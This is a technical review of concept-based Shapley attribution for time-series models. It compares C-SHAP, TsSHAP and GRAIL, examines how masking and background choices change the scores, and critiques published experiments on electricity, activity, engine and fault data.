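Change-point detection cuts the series into segments, and the level of each segment is its mean. The algorithm chooses the cuts that minimize the variation within segments plus a penalty for each cut, here 50. A higher penalty gives fewer levels.

The algorithm considers only every fortieth point as a possible cut, so it can miss the true position of a jump by up to 20 points. Subtracting the levels then leaves a false spike between the cut and the jump. To remove it, Jutte and Odyurt replace the points within 20 steps of each cut with smoothed random values that have the mean and spread of the previous segment. The series can still be rebuilt from the five components only if one of them absorbs the difference between the old and new values, and Jutte and Odyurt do not specify which.

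The paper defines peaks as outliers, meaning points below the first "quantile" or above the third. If this means quartiles, half of all points would count as peaks. The usual outlier rule sets each limit further out, by 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, and the paper may mean something similar. The method replaces each peak with the median plus some smoothed noise. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same series can give slightly different components, whereas the decomposition for lay users always gives the same ones.

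Scale is again the largest absolute value of what remains. The low-frequency component is a 75-point moving average, and the high-frequency component is the rest. The average does not separate frequencies sharply. It completely removes a wave that repeats every 75 points, but keeps 64 percent of a wave that repeats every 150 points. The other 36 percent counts as high frequency, so the 150-point wave contributes to both concepts.

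### What the residual concept measures

"Other" in Prophet and "high frequency" in the last two decompositions are residual concepts. If the model's output depends only on the named concepts, masking the residual never changes the output, so the residual scores exactly zero. A large residual score therefore means that the output depends on something the named concepts don't capture.

The score for "Other" doesn't show what the residual contains. It may be a cycle nobody named, a single event, or a named concept that the rules extracted badly. Suppose a linear model responds to the pump's 25-hour cycle, but the only cycle among the named concepts is daily. The credit for the pump's cycle then goes to "Other". If the analyst adds a 25-hour cycle, that credit moves to the new concept, and "Other" drops by the same amount. Adding likely candidates one at a time is therefore a practical way to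 find out what the residual contains.

A small residual score is weaker evidence than a large one, because the residual may contain two patterns that push the prediction in opposite directions. Their effects can cancel, leaving the score near zero even though the model uses both.

The name of a residual can also mislead. In the decomposition for lay users, the sharp edge of a sudden jump fits neither a straight line nor a slow wave, so much of it ends up in "high frequency". A reader of the chart would probably think of rapid vibration, although nothing oscillates. "High frequency and everything else" would be a clumsier but more accurate name.

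### Explaining a surrogate model

All these methods run the original model on altered series. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original. The original model first makes forecasts at many points in the past, using only the data available at each point. The surrogate then learns to reproduce these forecasts from features that people can understand, such as yesterday's value, the value in the same week last year, the maximum of the last three values, the month or a public holiday. The surrogate consists of many decision trees, so a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP can compute the scores.

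The features do not have to add up to the series, and they can overlap. Yesterday's value, for example, is also part of the average of the last six days. Trend here means time or a power of time, not a component extracted from the series. The surrogate can use it to follow a long-term rise.

For simple forecasters, TsSHAP's scores matched the known mechanism. For example, one forecaster predicted weekly jeans sales by repeating the value from 52 weeks earlier, and TsSHAP gave that value the highest score.

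TsSHAP's scores add up to the surrogate's forecast, so they don't account for the gap between that forecast and the original model's. On each of the five datasets Raykar and colleagues tested, the average gap was at most 2 percent for a forecaster that only repeats the last value, and between 12 and 21 percent for XGBoost, a more complex forecaster built from decision trees. For US unemployment, the surrogate missed the XGBoost forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points, about six times the typical month-to-month change. Analysts should therefore report this error next to the scores.

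## How is a concept switched off, and how much does that decide the result?

To measure what a trend contributes to a prediction, an analyst has to replace the trend with something else and run the model on the altered series. The trend cannot be left out entirely, because every series has some level and some slope, even if the slope is zero. Different replacements can make the same concept's score positive, negative or zero.

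### Borrowing components from other series

C-SHAP replaces switched-off components with the matching components of other series, called background samples, one sample at a time, and averages the model's outputs. The background samples determine what the scores compare the series with. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who can get a diploma but cannot become younger. A useful explanation might therefore compare them with someone of the same age, which gives age a score of zero. Similarly, an engineer who uses only healthy engines as background learns why the model treats this engine differently from a healthy one. If the background includes engines in all conditions, the scores explain why the model treats it differently from the average engine.

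Jutte and colleagues used the same 100 background samples for every model trained on a dataset. For the activity data, they drew 25 from each of the four classes (standing, walking, sitting and lying). If the output is a probability, an accurate and confident model will give "lying" an average of about 25 percent on these samples, however rarely people lie down in the full dataset. A prediction of 95 percent then leaves 70 percentage points to divide among the concepts. If only 5 percent of the background samples showed people lying down, there would be about 90 points to divide.

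The average also has a sampling error. Suppose a model predicts an engine's remaining life, and its outputs have a standard deviation of 50 cycles across the background samples. The average of 100 outputs then has a standard error of 5 cycles, so concepts whose scores differ by a cycle or two could switch rank if the background samples were redrawn.

The full coalition reproduces the series being explained, and the empty coalition reproduces the background samples, so the model receives real series in both cases. Every other coalition produces hybrids of the two. With six concepts, 62 of the 64 coalitions produce hybrids, which account for 6,200 of the 6,400 model runs when there are 100 background samples. The total to be divided among the concepts depends only on the model's outputs for real series, but every marginal contribution involves at least one hybrid coalition, so each concept's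 share depends on the model's outputs for hybrids.

Some hybrids are very unrealistic, especially when the decomposition multiplies components. In the decomposition for lay users, the scale rule divides a series by its largest fluctuation. If someone is sitting still, this leaves mostly sensor noise, stretched to a height of 1. Multiplying that noise by the scale of a walking person's series makes it as strong as a stride. Legs don't move like that, and the model has never had to classify such a series.

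### Zeros, means and samples

An analyst could also set masked components to zero or to their background mean. Take again the power line that can carry 4 megawatts and the model that returns the overload in the last hour. At that hour the trend is now 3 megawatts, the daily cycle 2 and the residual 0. There are two background samples, both with a trend of 1 and no residual. Their daily cycles are 0 and 4, so the average cycle is 2, the same as in the series itself. The table gives the payoff of each coalition and the resulting scores:

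| Replacement | Neither | Trend only | Cycle only | Both | Trend score | Cycle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Background mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background samples | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The series and the model are the same in each row, but the daily cycle raises the prediction, leaves it unchanged or lowers it depending on what it is compared with. Each score is correct for its own comparison. A cycle of 2 adds load compared with no cycle, and makes no difference compared with the average cycle, which is also 2. Compared with the cycles that actually occur, it avoids the overload that a cycle of 4 would cause.

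Replacing a switched-off component with its mean gives the same scores as replacing it with samples if the model is linear and the components add up to the input, because averaging before the model runs then gives the same result as averaging afterward. For other models, comparing the two sets of scores shows how much the choice matters. The comparison adds little compute, since masking with means takes only one model run per coalition.

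Switching a component off by setting it to zero suits some components better than others. Setting the fast detail to zero only makes the series smoother. But setting the scale to zero also sets everything it multiplies to zero, so in the decomposition for lay users, the low-frequency, variance and high-frequency concepts could not affect the output of any coalition without the scale.

A replacement can also resemble evidence for one of the classes. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) found this in *LCE*, which adapts *Explain Any Concept* to breast ultrasound. Their players were image segments, which they at first masked in black. Benign tumours look much like black patches in these images, and the network gave an entirely black image a 96 percent probability of being benign. By efficiency, the scores for "benign" could therefore add up to at most 4 percentage points, even for an image that the network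 classified as benign with complete certainty.

Kong and colleagues replaced the black pixels with random ones that had the same mean and variance as the dataset. Random pixels look like neither tumour nor tissue, so the network's response to them may also be arbitrary. A flat line in a heart recording carries a similar risk, because it can mean a loose electrode or a stopped heart. C-SHAP at least borrows its replacement components from real series, though the resulting combination is artificial.

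### When concepts go together

Concepts are often correlated. Suppose half of the background series come from large towns, with a flat trend of 3 megawatts and a daily cycle that swings by 2 megawatts. The other half come from small towns, with a flat trend of 1 megawatt and no daily cycle. The model averages demand over whole days, so it uses only the trend and returns 3 megawatts for a large town and 1 for a small one.

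To explain the prediction for a large town, the analyst has to mask the trend while keeping the daily cycle. Interventional masking draws the trend from all the background series, regardless of their cycle. Trends of 3 and 1 are drawn equally often, so the average output is 2. Conditional masking draws only from series with the same daily cycle. These all come from large towns, so the output is 3. The other payoffs are the same for both methods: 2 with neither concept, 3 with the trend alone and 3 with both. Interventional masking therefore gives the trend a score of 1 and the cycle 0. Conditional masking gives each 0.5, although the model ignores the cycle.

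C-SHAP uses interventional masking. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional masking, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by drawing the masked features independently of the retained ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this approximation is the right definition. In their view, to find out what a model uses, one must ask how its output changes when someone sets some inputs and leaves the rest alone. Setting one input does not change how the others are distributed, so the others should come from their usual joint distribution. This argument does not depend on what causes what outside the model.

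Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its deviation from the mean. In one test, they picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone recordings and fitted a model that predicted one from the other three. Over 1,000 repetitions, interventional scores came closer to the true contributions. This doesn't settle the dispute, because for a linear model their "true contribution" is exactly the interventional Shapley value. The stronger argument for the interventional version is that it gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, as most people would expect.

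Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression. The model used three of ten features, but conditional masking also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They point out that this could mislead someone who has removed a feature for fairness and wants to confirm that the model no longer uses it.

Conditional masking is also difficult in practice, because it needs background data that match the retained features. If every value in the input is unique, the only match is the input itself. Each non-empty coalition then has the same payoff, and all players get equal scores whatever the model does. Components extracted from real measurements would nearly always have this problem, since two series almost never have exactly the same trend or fast detail. Accepting near matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different scores when they changed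 the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and had no clear way to choose between them.

Even with interventional masking, the result depends on whether the masked components come from the same background sample. In C-SHAP they do, so they are consistent with one another, although they may not be consistent with the retained components. Suppose two concepts are both 0 in half of the series and both 1 in the other half, and the model multiplies them. Its average output on real series is 0.5. If each masked component came from a separately drawn sample, the average would be 0.25, and the scores for a series with both concepts at 1 would add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

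The drawback of interventional masking is that it tests the model on off-manifold inputs, which are unlike any data that could really occur. Suppose the model for the towns has a flaw and returns 11 for a series with a trend of 3 and no daily cycle. No town has such demand, so tests on real data would not reveal the flaw. But C-SHAP creates this combination when it masks the daily cycle of a large town. The payoff for the trend alone then rises from 3 to 7, and the scores become 3 for the trend and −2 for the daily cycle, even though the model still returns the trend on every real series.

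These scores contain a useful warning for someone who wants to know how the model might behave in a new kind of town, but they are misleading for someone who only wants to know why the forecast for this town is high.

### Replacements that look real

Some methods use regions of the series as players, so they can replace one region without changing the rest, and try to make the replacement fit its surroundings. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) learns short characteristic shapes and looks for the segments that match them. It masks a segment with a straight line between its two ends, because zeros or means often cause abrupt jumps at the edges. The result can still be unrealistic, for example when a straight line replaces the main spike of a heartbeat.

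*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) presents GS-SHAP, a method for series with several variables. It groups variables that depend on each other and divides time where the distribution of the data changes. Each player is one group of variables during one interval, so a pattern that involves several variables at once can get a single score.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generates a new version of each region it masks. In a heartbeat, the regions are the waves that cardiologists name and the stretches between them. The waves are the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the sharp QRS complex, when the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover. The method describes each region with a few readable features, such as its level, its slope, and the height and position of its main peak.

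When a feature is absent, GRAIL draws a new value for it from a reference group, by default recordings labelled normal. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that can produce random curves with chosen properties, then draws a new curve for the region. The curve must match the features and the signal on either side. The payoff is the classifier's average output on the complete recording, in log-odds. Since a few features cannot reproduce a region exactly, each region also has a player for the rest of its shape, like the residual concept in C-SHAP, so the classifier receives the original recording when every player is present.

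Patient details such as age and sex can also be players, which lets an explanation show effects that one limited to the signal could not. Menadjiev and colleagues tried this on 40 recordings with a model that detects a thickened heart muscle. Age had an average absolute score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex, and it ranked highest in 62.5 percent of the recordings.

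GRAIL's scores are Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players that belong to groups. They average a player's marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. Suppose the height and width of the QRS complex form one group and age forms another, and the payoff is 1 if age and at least one of the two QRS features are present, and 0 otherwise. Over all six orders, the Shapley values are 2/3 for age and 1/6 for each QRS feature. Only four orders keep the QRS features together, and over these the Owen values are 1/2 for age and 1/4 for each QRS feature. The QRS complex as a whole gets 1/2, the same as if it were a single player, so describing a region with more features does not change its share.

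GRAIL estimates Owen values from 128 random orders. In one synthetic example, the error was about 14 percent of the average score. Explaining one heartbeat took 17.9 seconds on average, so Menadjiev and colleagues also trained a network that approximates the scores in a few hundredths of a second.

### GRAIL against C-SHAP

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods, including C-SHAP and GS-SHAP, on six datasets. They measured faithfulness, defined here as the rank correlation between the players' scores and the change in the model's output when each player is removed. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are opposite. They tested both an on-manifold removal rule, which regenerates a region as GRAIL does, and an off-manifold rule, which splices in a filler that need not fit the surrounding signal.

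| Dataset | Samples | C-SHAP, on-manifold | GRAIL, on-manifold | C-SHAP, off-manifold | GRAIL, off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | 30 | −0.397 | 0.872 | 0.484 | −0.184 |
| Synthetic series with extra features | 30 | 0.401 | 0.921 | 0.217 | 0.219 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 100 | 0.659 | 0.828 | 0.402 | 0.374 |
| Heart recordings with age and sex (LUDB) | 20 | 0.437 | 0.657 | 0.295 | 0.535 |
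| Engine sensor (FordA) | 24 | −0.023 | 0.864 | 0.231 | 0.048 |
| Semiconductor sensor (Wafer) | 24 | 0.000 | 0.542 | 0.048 | −0.079 |

GRAIL did better than C-SHAP on all six datasets under the on-manifold removal rule. Under the off-manifold rule, it was clearly ahead only on LUDB, about level on two datasets and behind on the other three. On the synthetic series, GRAIL's scores were the same in both tests, but its ranking of the regions was close to the model's responses under one rule and slightly worse than random under the other.

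The on-manifold rule favours GRAIL, because GRAIL's scores measure the effect of this kind of regeneration. Menadjiev and colleagues call the corresponding advantage of other methods under the off-manifold rule "teaching to the test", so they report results under both rules. GRAIL does not have the highest off-manifold score on any of the six datasets, so the results do not support their claim that it still wins on real data under that rule. On ECG, for example, WindowSHAP scored 0.517 and GRAIL 0.374.

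The figures for C-SHAP are less reliable than those for GRAIL. Menadjiev and colleagues wrote their own version of C-SHAP because they found no public code. (They say the same of GS-SHAP, although the conference version of Kim and Park's paper links to a repository.) They describe C-SHAP as removing a player "by off-manifold mean or splice replacement". But C-SHAP exchanges a component along the whole series, rather than filling a gap in time, and averages the model's outputs over many background samples. If their version replaced components with a mean, the scores they report could differ from C-SHAP's as much as the rows of the power-line table differ from each other.

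The benchmark also ranks regions, whereas C-SHAP scores concepts that have no position, so testing it required converting a score for "trend" into scores for the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. Menadjiev and colleagues state that all the baselines used the same regions, but they do not explain the conversion in the main text or the appendices. Spreading a trend's score evenly over time would rank long regions above short ones. Spreading it in proportion to the component's size would favour regions where the trend is far from zero. C-SHAP's −0.397 on the synthetic series may therefore reflect the conversion more than the method, and none of these figures measure how well C-SHAP ranks concepts.

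GRAIL's lead also varied between tests. In an appendix, Menadjiev and colleagues tested different reference groups on other selections of the data. With the default group, GRAIL's on-manifold faithfulness was 0.694 on ECG and 0.620 on the synthetic series, well below the 0.828 and 0.872 in the main comparison. When GRAIL had to find the ECG regions itself, it scored 0.496, lower than C-SHAP's 0.659, though C-SHAP used regions that cardiologists had marked.

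The regeneration is meant to be "on-manifold", but it does not fully achieve this. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether held-out regions fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1, the mismatch was between 0.23 and 0.40, so the predicted ranges do not accurately reflect how much real regions vary. The generator fitted the synthetic series worst. Their regenerated regions scored 2.24 on one measure of distance from the originals, compared with 0.36 for ECG. The background of the synthetic series is noise that is independent at each point, whereas the generator produces smooth curves. A smooth stretch within that noise is unrealistic too, and one of GRAIL's largest leads over C-SHAP comes from these data.

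The clearest evidence that the replacement matters comes from a test in which Menadjiev and colleagues exchanged only the generator. They used 40 evaluations on the synthetic series and compared the Gaussian process with two neural networks:

| Generator | On-manifold | Off-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

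The diffusion model ran with far fewer random orders, which probably explains part of its low on-manifold score. But the autoencoder did not have this limitation, and its off-manifold score is also much higher than that of the Gaussian process. The classifier and the rules of the game were the same each time, so the scores changed because the replacements changed.

The choice of reference group had much less effect on faithfulness. With marked regions, five alternatives scored between 0.669 and 0.696 on ECG. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that this choice changes what an explanation means more than how faithful it is. For example, a score relative to normal heartbeats and one relative to all heartbeats can both be accurate but mean different things.

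Conditional masking, one of the five alternatives, gave every region exactly the same score as interventional masking. This is because GRAIL conditions an absent feature only on other features of the same region, and the Owen value of a whole region depends only on coalitions in which each region is entirely present or entirely absent, so an absent region has no retained features of its own to condition on. The identical scores therefore don't show that the choice of masking is harmless for correlated concepts. GRAIL also does not match a regenerated QRS complex to the patient's T wave, except where the two regions touch, so even a recording made of realistic regions can be one that no heart would produce.

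## What have experiments on time-series models found?

The researchers who developed C-SHAP ran most of the experiments with concept-level scores for time series. They applied it to models that forecast electricity demand, recognise activities from a motion sensor, predict the remaining life of aircraft engines and detect faults in a small computer. In all four cases the highest-scoring concepts were plausible. How much we can learn about the models from this depends on what else could have produced the same scores.

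### Electricity demand and the last hour

In the first version of their paper, Jutte and colleagues explained a recurrent network that forecasts demand for the next hour from the previous week (168 hours). The concepts were Prophet's components: growth, seasonal cycles and the remainder, "Other". Growth mattered most, and "Other" was not negligible. Each concept's score followed the last value of its component, so a cycle that was high in the final hour tended to raise the forecast.

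The formula for linear models explains this pattern. The simplest linear forecaster repeats the last hour's demand. Its weight is 1 for that hour and 0 for the other 167, so a concept's score is just the last value of its component minus the background average for that hour. Suppose demand in the last hour is 970 megawatts, made up as follows:

| Concept | Last value | Background average | Score |
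|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Daily cycle | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Other | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Total | 970 | 700 | 270 |

This forecaster reproduces all three findings. Growth ranks first, every score follows the last value, and "Other" counts because its last value has the same weight in the forecast as the rest. But the forecaster doesn't measure growth. If demand in the last hour was the same, it would make the same forecast after a week of rising demand as after a week of falling demand.

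Jutte and colleagues trained a nonlinear network, but demand usually changes little within an hour, so an accurate forecast for the next hour probably depends heavily on demand in the last hour. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that the forecast depends on the recent level of demand, but not the broader claim that the model relies on growth. Growth gets a large attribution because Prophet assigns most of the differences in that level to it.

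Scores for single time points would help to separate the two readings. Jutte and colleagues recommend using them alongside concept scores, because time-point scores show which regions of a series matter and concept scores show which aspects of the pattern matter. If nearly all the time-point credit fell on the last few hours, "growth" would mean little more than "how high demand is now". Running the model on two weeks that end with the same few hours, one after a rise and the other after a fall, would test this directly.

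### Sitting, standing and walking

The revised version of the paper replaces the electricity example with two others. The first uses OPPORTUNITY, a dataset of sensor recordings from four people doing daily activities. Jutte and colleagues used one axis of an accelerometer worn above the right knee, which was the most influential signal in a preliminary analysis. They cut the recordings into windows of 90 points, about three seconds each, with each overlapping the next by half. This gave 11,517 windows for training and 1,967 for testing. The task is to label each window as standing, walking, sitting or lying.

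Researchers trained ten recurrent networks on the raw windows and, for each of two decompositions, ten more on the components. They computed global scores for each network over the test windows and compared the ten networks in each group. With the decomposition for lay users, bias (the average level) and scale (the size of the largest fluctuation) mattered most.

Both results fit how people move. An accelerometer at rest measures gravity, so its average reading depends on the tilt of the leg, which differs between standing and sitting. Walking produces larger fluctuations than the other three activities, and scale measures the size of these fluctuations.

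The explanations were similar for concept-agnostic and concept-informed models. Only the concept-agnostic models need the masked components recombined into one series, so the ranking is unlikely to come from that step alone. Other artefacts are still possible, because both kinds of model used the same decomposition and the same 100 background samples.

The global averages also don't show which activities each concept helps to tell apart. The thigh is roughly horizontal when someone sits or lies down, so its tilt may separate these two much less well than it separates sitting from standing. The averages also include the windows that the concept-agnostic networks mislabel, about a quarter of the total. Individual windows can differ from the average. In one that Jutte and colleagues show, trend ranked above bias.

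### The remaining life of an engine

The second example uses simulated aircraft engines whose damage grows until they fail. The model receives 100 cycles of one measurement, the pressure at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor, and predicts how many cycles the engine has left. Jutte and colleagues had 2,086 windows for training and 70 for testing, with one test window from each test engine that had run for at least 100 cycles.

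The paper says that consecutive training windows overlap by five cycles, but the total of 2,086 windows fits a shift of five cycles instead. The 100 training engines run for about 206 cycles each on average, so 100-cycle windows with an overlap of five would give at most a few windows per engine. With a shift of five, neighbouring windows share 95 of their 100 cycles, so the 2,086 windows contain far less independent information than the same number of non-overlapping windows would.

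Trend had the highest average score. Jutte and colleagues conclude that the linear change in pressure is the best indicator of remaining life, which makes sense for a compressor that is wearing out. In their example from one of these test engines, KernelSHAP spreads credit across time points, while C-SHAP singles out the trend.

As with electricity demand, the trend could score highly even if the network used only the last few cycles, because part of the pressure at the end of a window comes from the trend component. The KernelSHAP chart is some evidence against this, because its credit is spread out rather than concentrated at the end of the window. However, the chart covers a single prediction, and KernelSHAP estimates 100 scores from a sample of coalitions, so sampling noise may account for some of the spread.

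### Do models trained on concepts predict better?

Jutte and colleagues suggested that giving a model the concepts directly could improve its accuracy. Their two datasets allow a fair comparison because the networks for each dataset differ only in the number of input channels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten training runs. The engine error is the root mean square error, which weights large errors more heavily than small ones.

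| Input to the model | Activity accuracy (%) | Engine-life error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw series | 75.78 ± 3.57 | 20.87 ± 1.08 |
| Components for lay users | 76.87 ± 1.24 | 21.83 ± 1.38 |
| Wavelet components | 73.59 ± 1.45 | 22.45 ± 1.46 |

Neither the activity data nor the engine data shows that concepts make a model more accurate. On the activity data, accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher with the components for lay users than with the raw series. With ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. On the engine data, the raw series gave the lowest error.

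The choice of decomposition made a clearer difference. On the activity data, networks trained on the components for lay users were 3.3 points more accurate than those trained on wavelet components, a gap of more than five standard errors. Both decompositions keep all the information in the original series, so only its form differed. The decomposition for lay users may have done better because it puts bias and scale, the two most influential concepts, in their own channels. Its accuracy also varied much less between training runs than that of the raw series, though this advantage did not appear on the engine data.

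Cu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report larger gains for electricity prices in *A Time Series Decomposition-Based Interpretable Electricity Price Forecasting Method*. They studied five-minute prices from a market in the United States and one in Queensland, Australia. They split the price into a trend and a "variation" component, which combines the seasonal cycle and the remainder. Two models forecast each component separately, and the sum of the component forecasts is the price forecast. The root mean square error was 31 percent lower on the American data and 28 percent lower on the Australian data than with the same two models without the decomposition.

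Part of this gain may come from information about the future. The decomposition they used, STL, smooths each value with its neighbours on both sides, and their list of steps places it before model training. If they decomposed the whole month at once, the trend just before a forecast was calculated partly from prices the model was supposed to predict, which a forecaster in a real market would not have. Jutte and colleagues avoid this problem by decomposing each window separately.

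*Nickel price forecasting based on empirical mode decomposition and deep learning model* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain. It splits the nickel price into nine oscillating components, from fast to slow, and a trend. A network receives these components together with the prices of seven other metals. The network's average error in next-day forecasts was 1.20 percent, against 1.26 percent for the same type of network without the decomposition. Without the other metals' prices, the network with the decomposition had an error of 1.27 percent, so the components of the nickel price alone gave no advantage.

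### Which players do the applied studies score?

Jutte and colleagues cite the study of electricity prices by Cu and colleagues as one of two examples of the earlier work that their concept-informed variant generalizes. But the trend and the variation are what the models in that study predict, not the players. The players are the models' inputs, such as the price five minutes or a day earlier.

Their scores therefore show what helps to predict the trend, not how much the trend contributes to the price. For one of their two models, they compared the contributions of earlier prices with those of all other inputs:

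| What the model predicts | Share of earlier prices, United States | Share of earlier prices, Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 3% | 90% |
| Trend | 67% | 87% |
| Variation | 41% | 69% |

The 3 percent for the American price looks strange, since recent prices are usually a good guide to the next one. The explanation is probably the other two inputs, the capability price and the performance price. The clearing price in this market is their sum, so a model that receives the current values of both needs almost nothing else. If that is what happened, the low score is correct but results from an accounting rule, and the model would be of little use for forecasting.

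The other example is a medical study, *Comparison of Electrocardiogram between Dilated Cardiomyopathy and Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* (2024), in which Han, Ding and colleagues wanted to distinguish two diseases of the heart muscle without an invasive examination of the arteries. They cut recordings from 87 patients into 6,533 heartbeats, decomposed each heartbeat and kept five components. They then calculated 15 features from these components, including several measures of irregularity. The best classifier was right 98.30 percent of the time.

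Han and colleagues applied SHAP to this classifier, with the calculated features as the players. A score might therefore be for the irregularity of the second component rather than the component itself. Such a feature is further from the original signal than a trend or a daily cycle, and a cardiologist would probably find it harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report the SHAP results only in the appendix and do not use them when discussing their findings.

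The classifier's high accuracy may also partly reflect how the data were split. Each patient contributed about 75 heartbeats on average. Han and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, but they do not mention keeping each patient's heartbeats together. If they divided the data by heartbeat, the classifier could do well by matching a heartbeat to others from the same patient. The attribution scores would then show which features identify a patient, and these may not be the features that distinguish the diseases.

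The nickel study comes closer to C-SHAP because the components are inputs to the network and receive their own scores. The two slowest oscillations ranked highest. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that slow movements decisively influence forecasts further ahead. The explanation from the electricity example also applies here. Slow components contain most of the differences in price level, so they would receive most of the credit even if the forecaster simply repeated today's price.

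### An explanation used to improve a model

In their fault-detection study, Jutte and Odyurt also used the scores to change a model. They recorded the electrical current of a single-board computer while it detected objects in images. The computer ran either normally, with a faulty cooling fan, or with a voltage that was too low and unsteady. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the series, identified the condition from windows of 100 points with 83.78 percent accuracy.

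The concept "levels" had the highest average score, followed by high frequency and peaks. Most errors were confusions between normal operation and the faulty fan. Jutte and Odyurt plotted the training data and found that the levels of these two conditions overlap. Many errors occurred within this overlap, at levels between 0.680 and 0.700.

They reasoned that a longer window would more often include several levels, which would make an ambiguous one easier to interpret. They then trained new networks on longer windows:

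| Window length | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 83.78% | 16.2% |
| 200 points | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| 400 points | 92.3% | 7.7% |

The errors fell by more than half. Jutte and Odyurt had also expected the scores for levels to rise, and they did. These results support the explanation better than a plausible chart would, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have been wrong.

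The prediction was fairly safe, however, because a window of 400 points gives the network four times as much data for each decision, which often helps regardless of what the network relies on. A designer without any explanation could have tried the same three lengths and chosen the longest, using the same three training runs and none of the additional model runs for the explanations. The plot of overlapping levels requires only the decomposition and the class labels, not Shapley values, although the scores did give a reason to look at levels first.

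Some of the supporting observations follow partly from the way Shapley values work. Jutte and Odyurt's scores measure support for the true class. When the network misclassifies a window, its output for that class is low, so by efficiency the total of the scores must be low. It is therefore unsurprising that the score for levels, the largest, dropped where the network made mistakes. For the same reason, a more accurate network will tend to have higher scores for the true class, so the rise in the score for levels is weak evidence that levels caused the improvement.

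The test data are also narrow. They are windows from six recordings, two for each condition, and each recording covers the processing of one image. The recordings come from three of the dataset's 24 combinations of workload, processor core and condition. Overlapping windows from one recording resemble each other, so thousands of them do not amount to thousands of independent tests. Jutte and Odyurt used the same recordings to study the errors and to measure the improvement, so new recordings would give a better estimate.

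Jutte and Odyurt argue that a reasoned adjustment makes a model more reliable than a search over possible designs, but they leave comparisons with automatic tuning and with other explanations, such as WindowSHAP, to future work. Until someone makes those comparisons, the experiment shows only that the explanation was compatible with a good design decision, not that it was necessary. A harder test would use a case where the scores recommend something less obvious, such as the shorter window that Jutte and Odyurt say might benefit a model that depends on abrupt changes. If the scores correctly predicted when less data would help, general experience with longer windows could not explain the success.

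### Agreement with intuition

In the activity and engine experiments, the main check on the scores is whether they make sense. Jutte and colleagues relate the scores to human intuition and call the reliance on bias and scale reasonable. A sensible ranking is weak evidence for the scores because many different rankings would have seemed sensible, although a nonsensical one would have been a warning.

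A plausible justification would have been easy to find whichever of the decomposition's six concepts had ranked first on the activity data. Low frequency could reflect the rhythm of walking, and high frequency the impact of each step. Variance could show that someone started or stopped moving within the window, and trend that they were sitting down. Nobody specified in advance which ranking would count against the method, so the result could hardly have failed the check.

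Intuitions about which concepts matter are also based more on the task than on the model. People expect the tilt of the leg to matter because it differs between activities. An explanation method that ignored the network and only listed the concepts that differ most between classes would probably satisfy them equally well.

The same weakness affects a statistical check in the electricity-price study. Cu and colleagues compared their SHAP scores with a structural equation model, which estimates how groups of variables influence one another. The two methods agreed on where earlier prices mattered more and where they mattered less. But the structural equation model describes the market data, not the forecasting model, so the agreement shows only that the scores resemble relationships in the data.

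Retraining a model on only its highest-scoring inputs checks the scores against the model's performance. *Short-term load forecasting using a metaheuristic optimized temporal fusion transformer* describes a model whose inputs include past electricity demand and components of weather variables such as temperature and humidity. Retraining it on only the top ten inputs improved its accuracy. This suggests that the highest-scoring inputs were useful, although removing inputs can also help because a smaller model is less likely to learn noise. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with ten inputs chosen at random or by their correlation with demand.

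Menadjiev and colleagues, an independent group, measured the faithfulness of C-SHAP numerically, but their benchmark ranks regions of a series rather than concepts. Jutte and colleagues, who developed C-SHAP, call for studies with domain experts and lay users. Those studies could show whether people understand the explanations, which is separate from whether the explanations are correct.

The lack of an independent check matters most when the scores are surprising. If the high-frequency component had dominated the engine predictions, the network might have learned to use sensor noise, or the decomposition might have put part of the trend in the wrong component. Researchers relying on intuition would have found the result suspicious, but could not have told which of these had happened.

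## How does the idea work for images, text and internal activations?

A formula can define the trend of a time series, but nobody has one for stripes in a photograph or disappointment in a film review. Researchers who explain image and text models therefore define concepts in other ways, such as collecting pictures that show the concept or treating each object in a photograph as a concept. Methods also differ in the payoff they divide among concepts. C-SHAP divides a prediction, while others divide a network's accuracy or the similarity between two texts, so a score of 0.3 can mean quite different things.

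### Directions in a network's activations

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) looks for concepts in these activations. ConceptSHAP builds on the paper's method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which does not itself use Shapley values.

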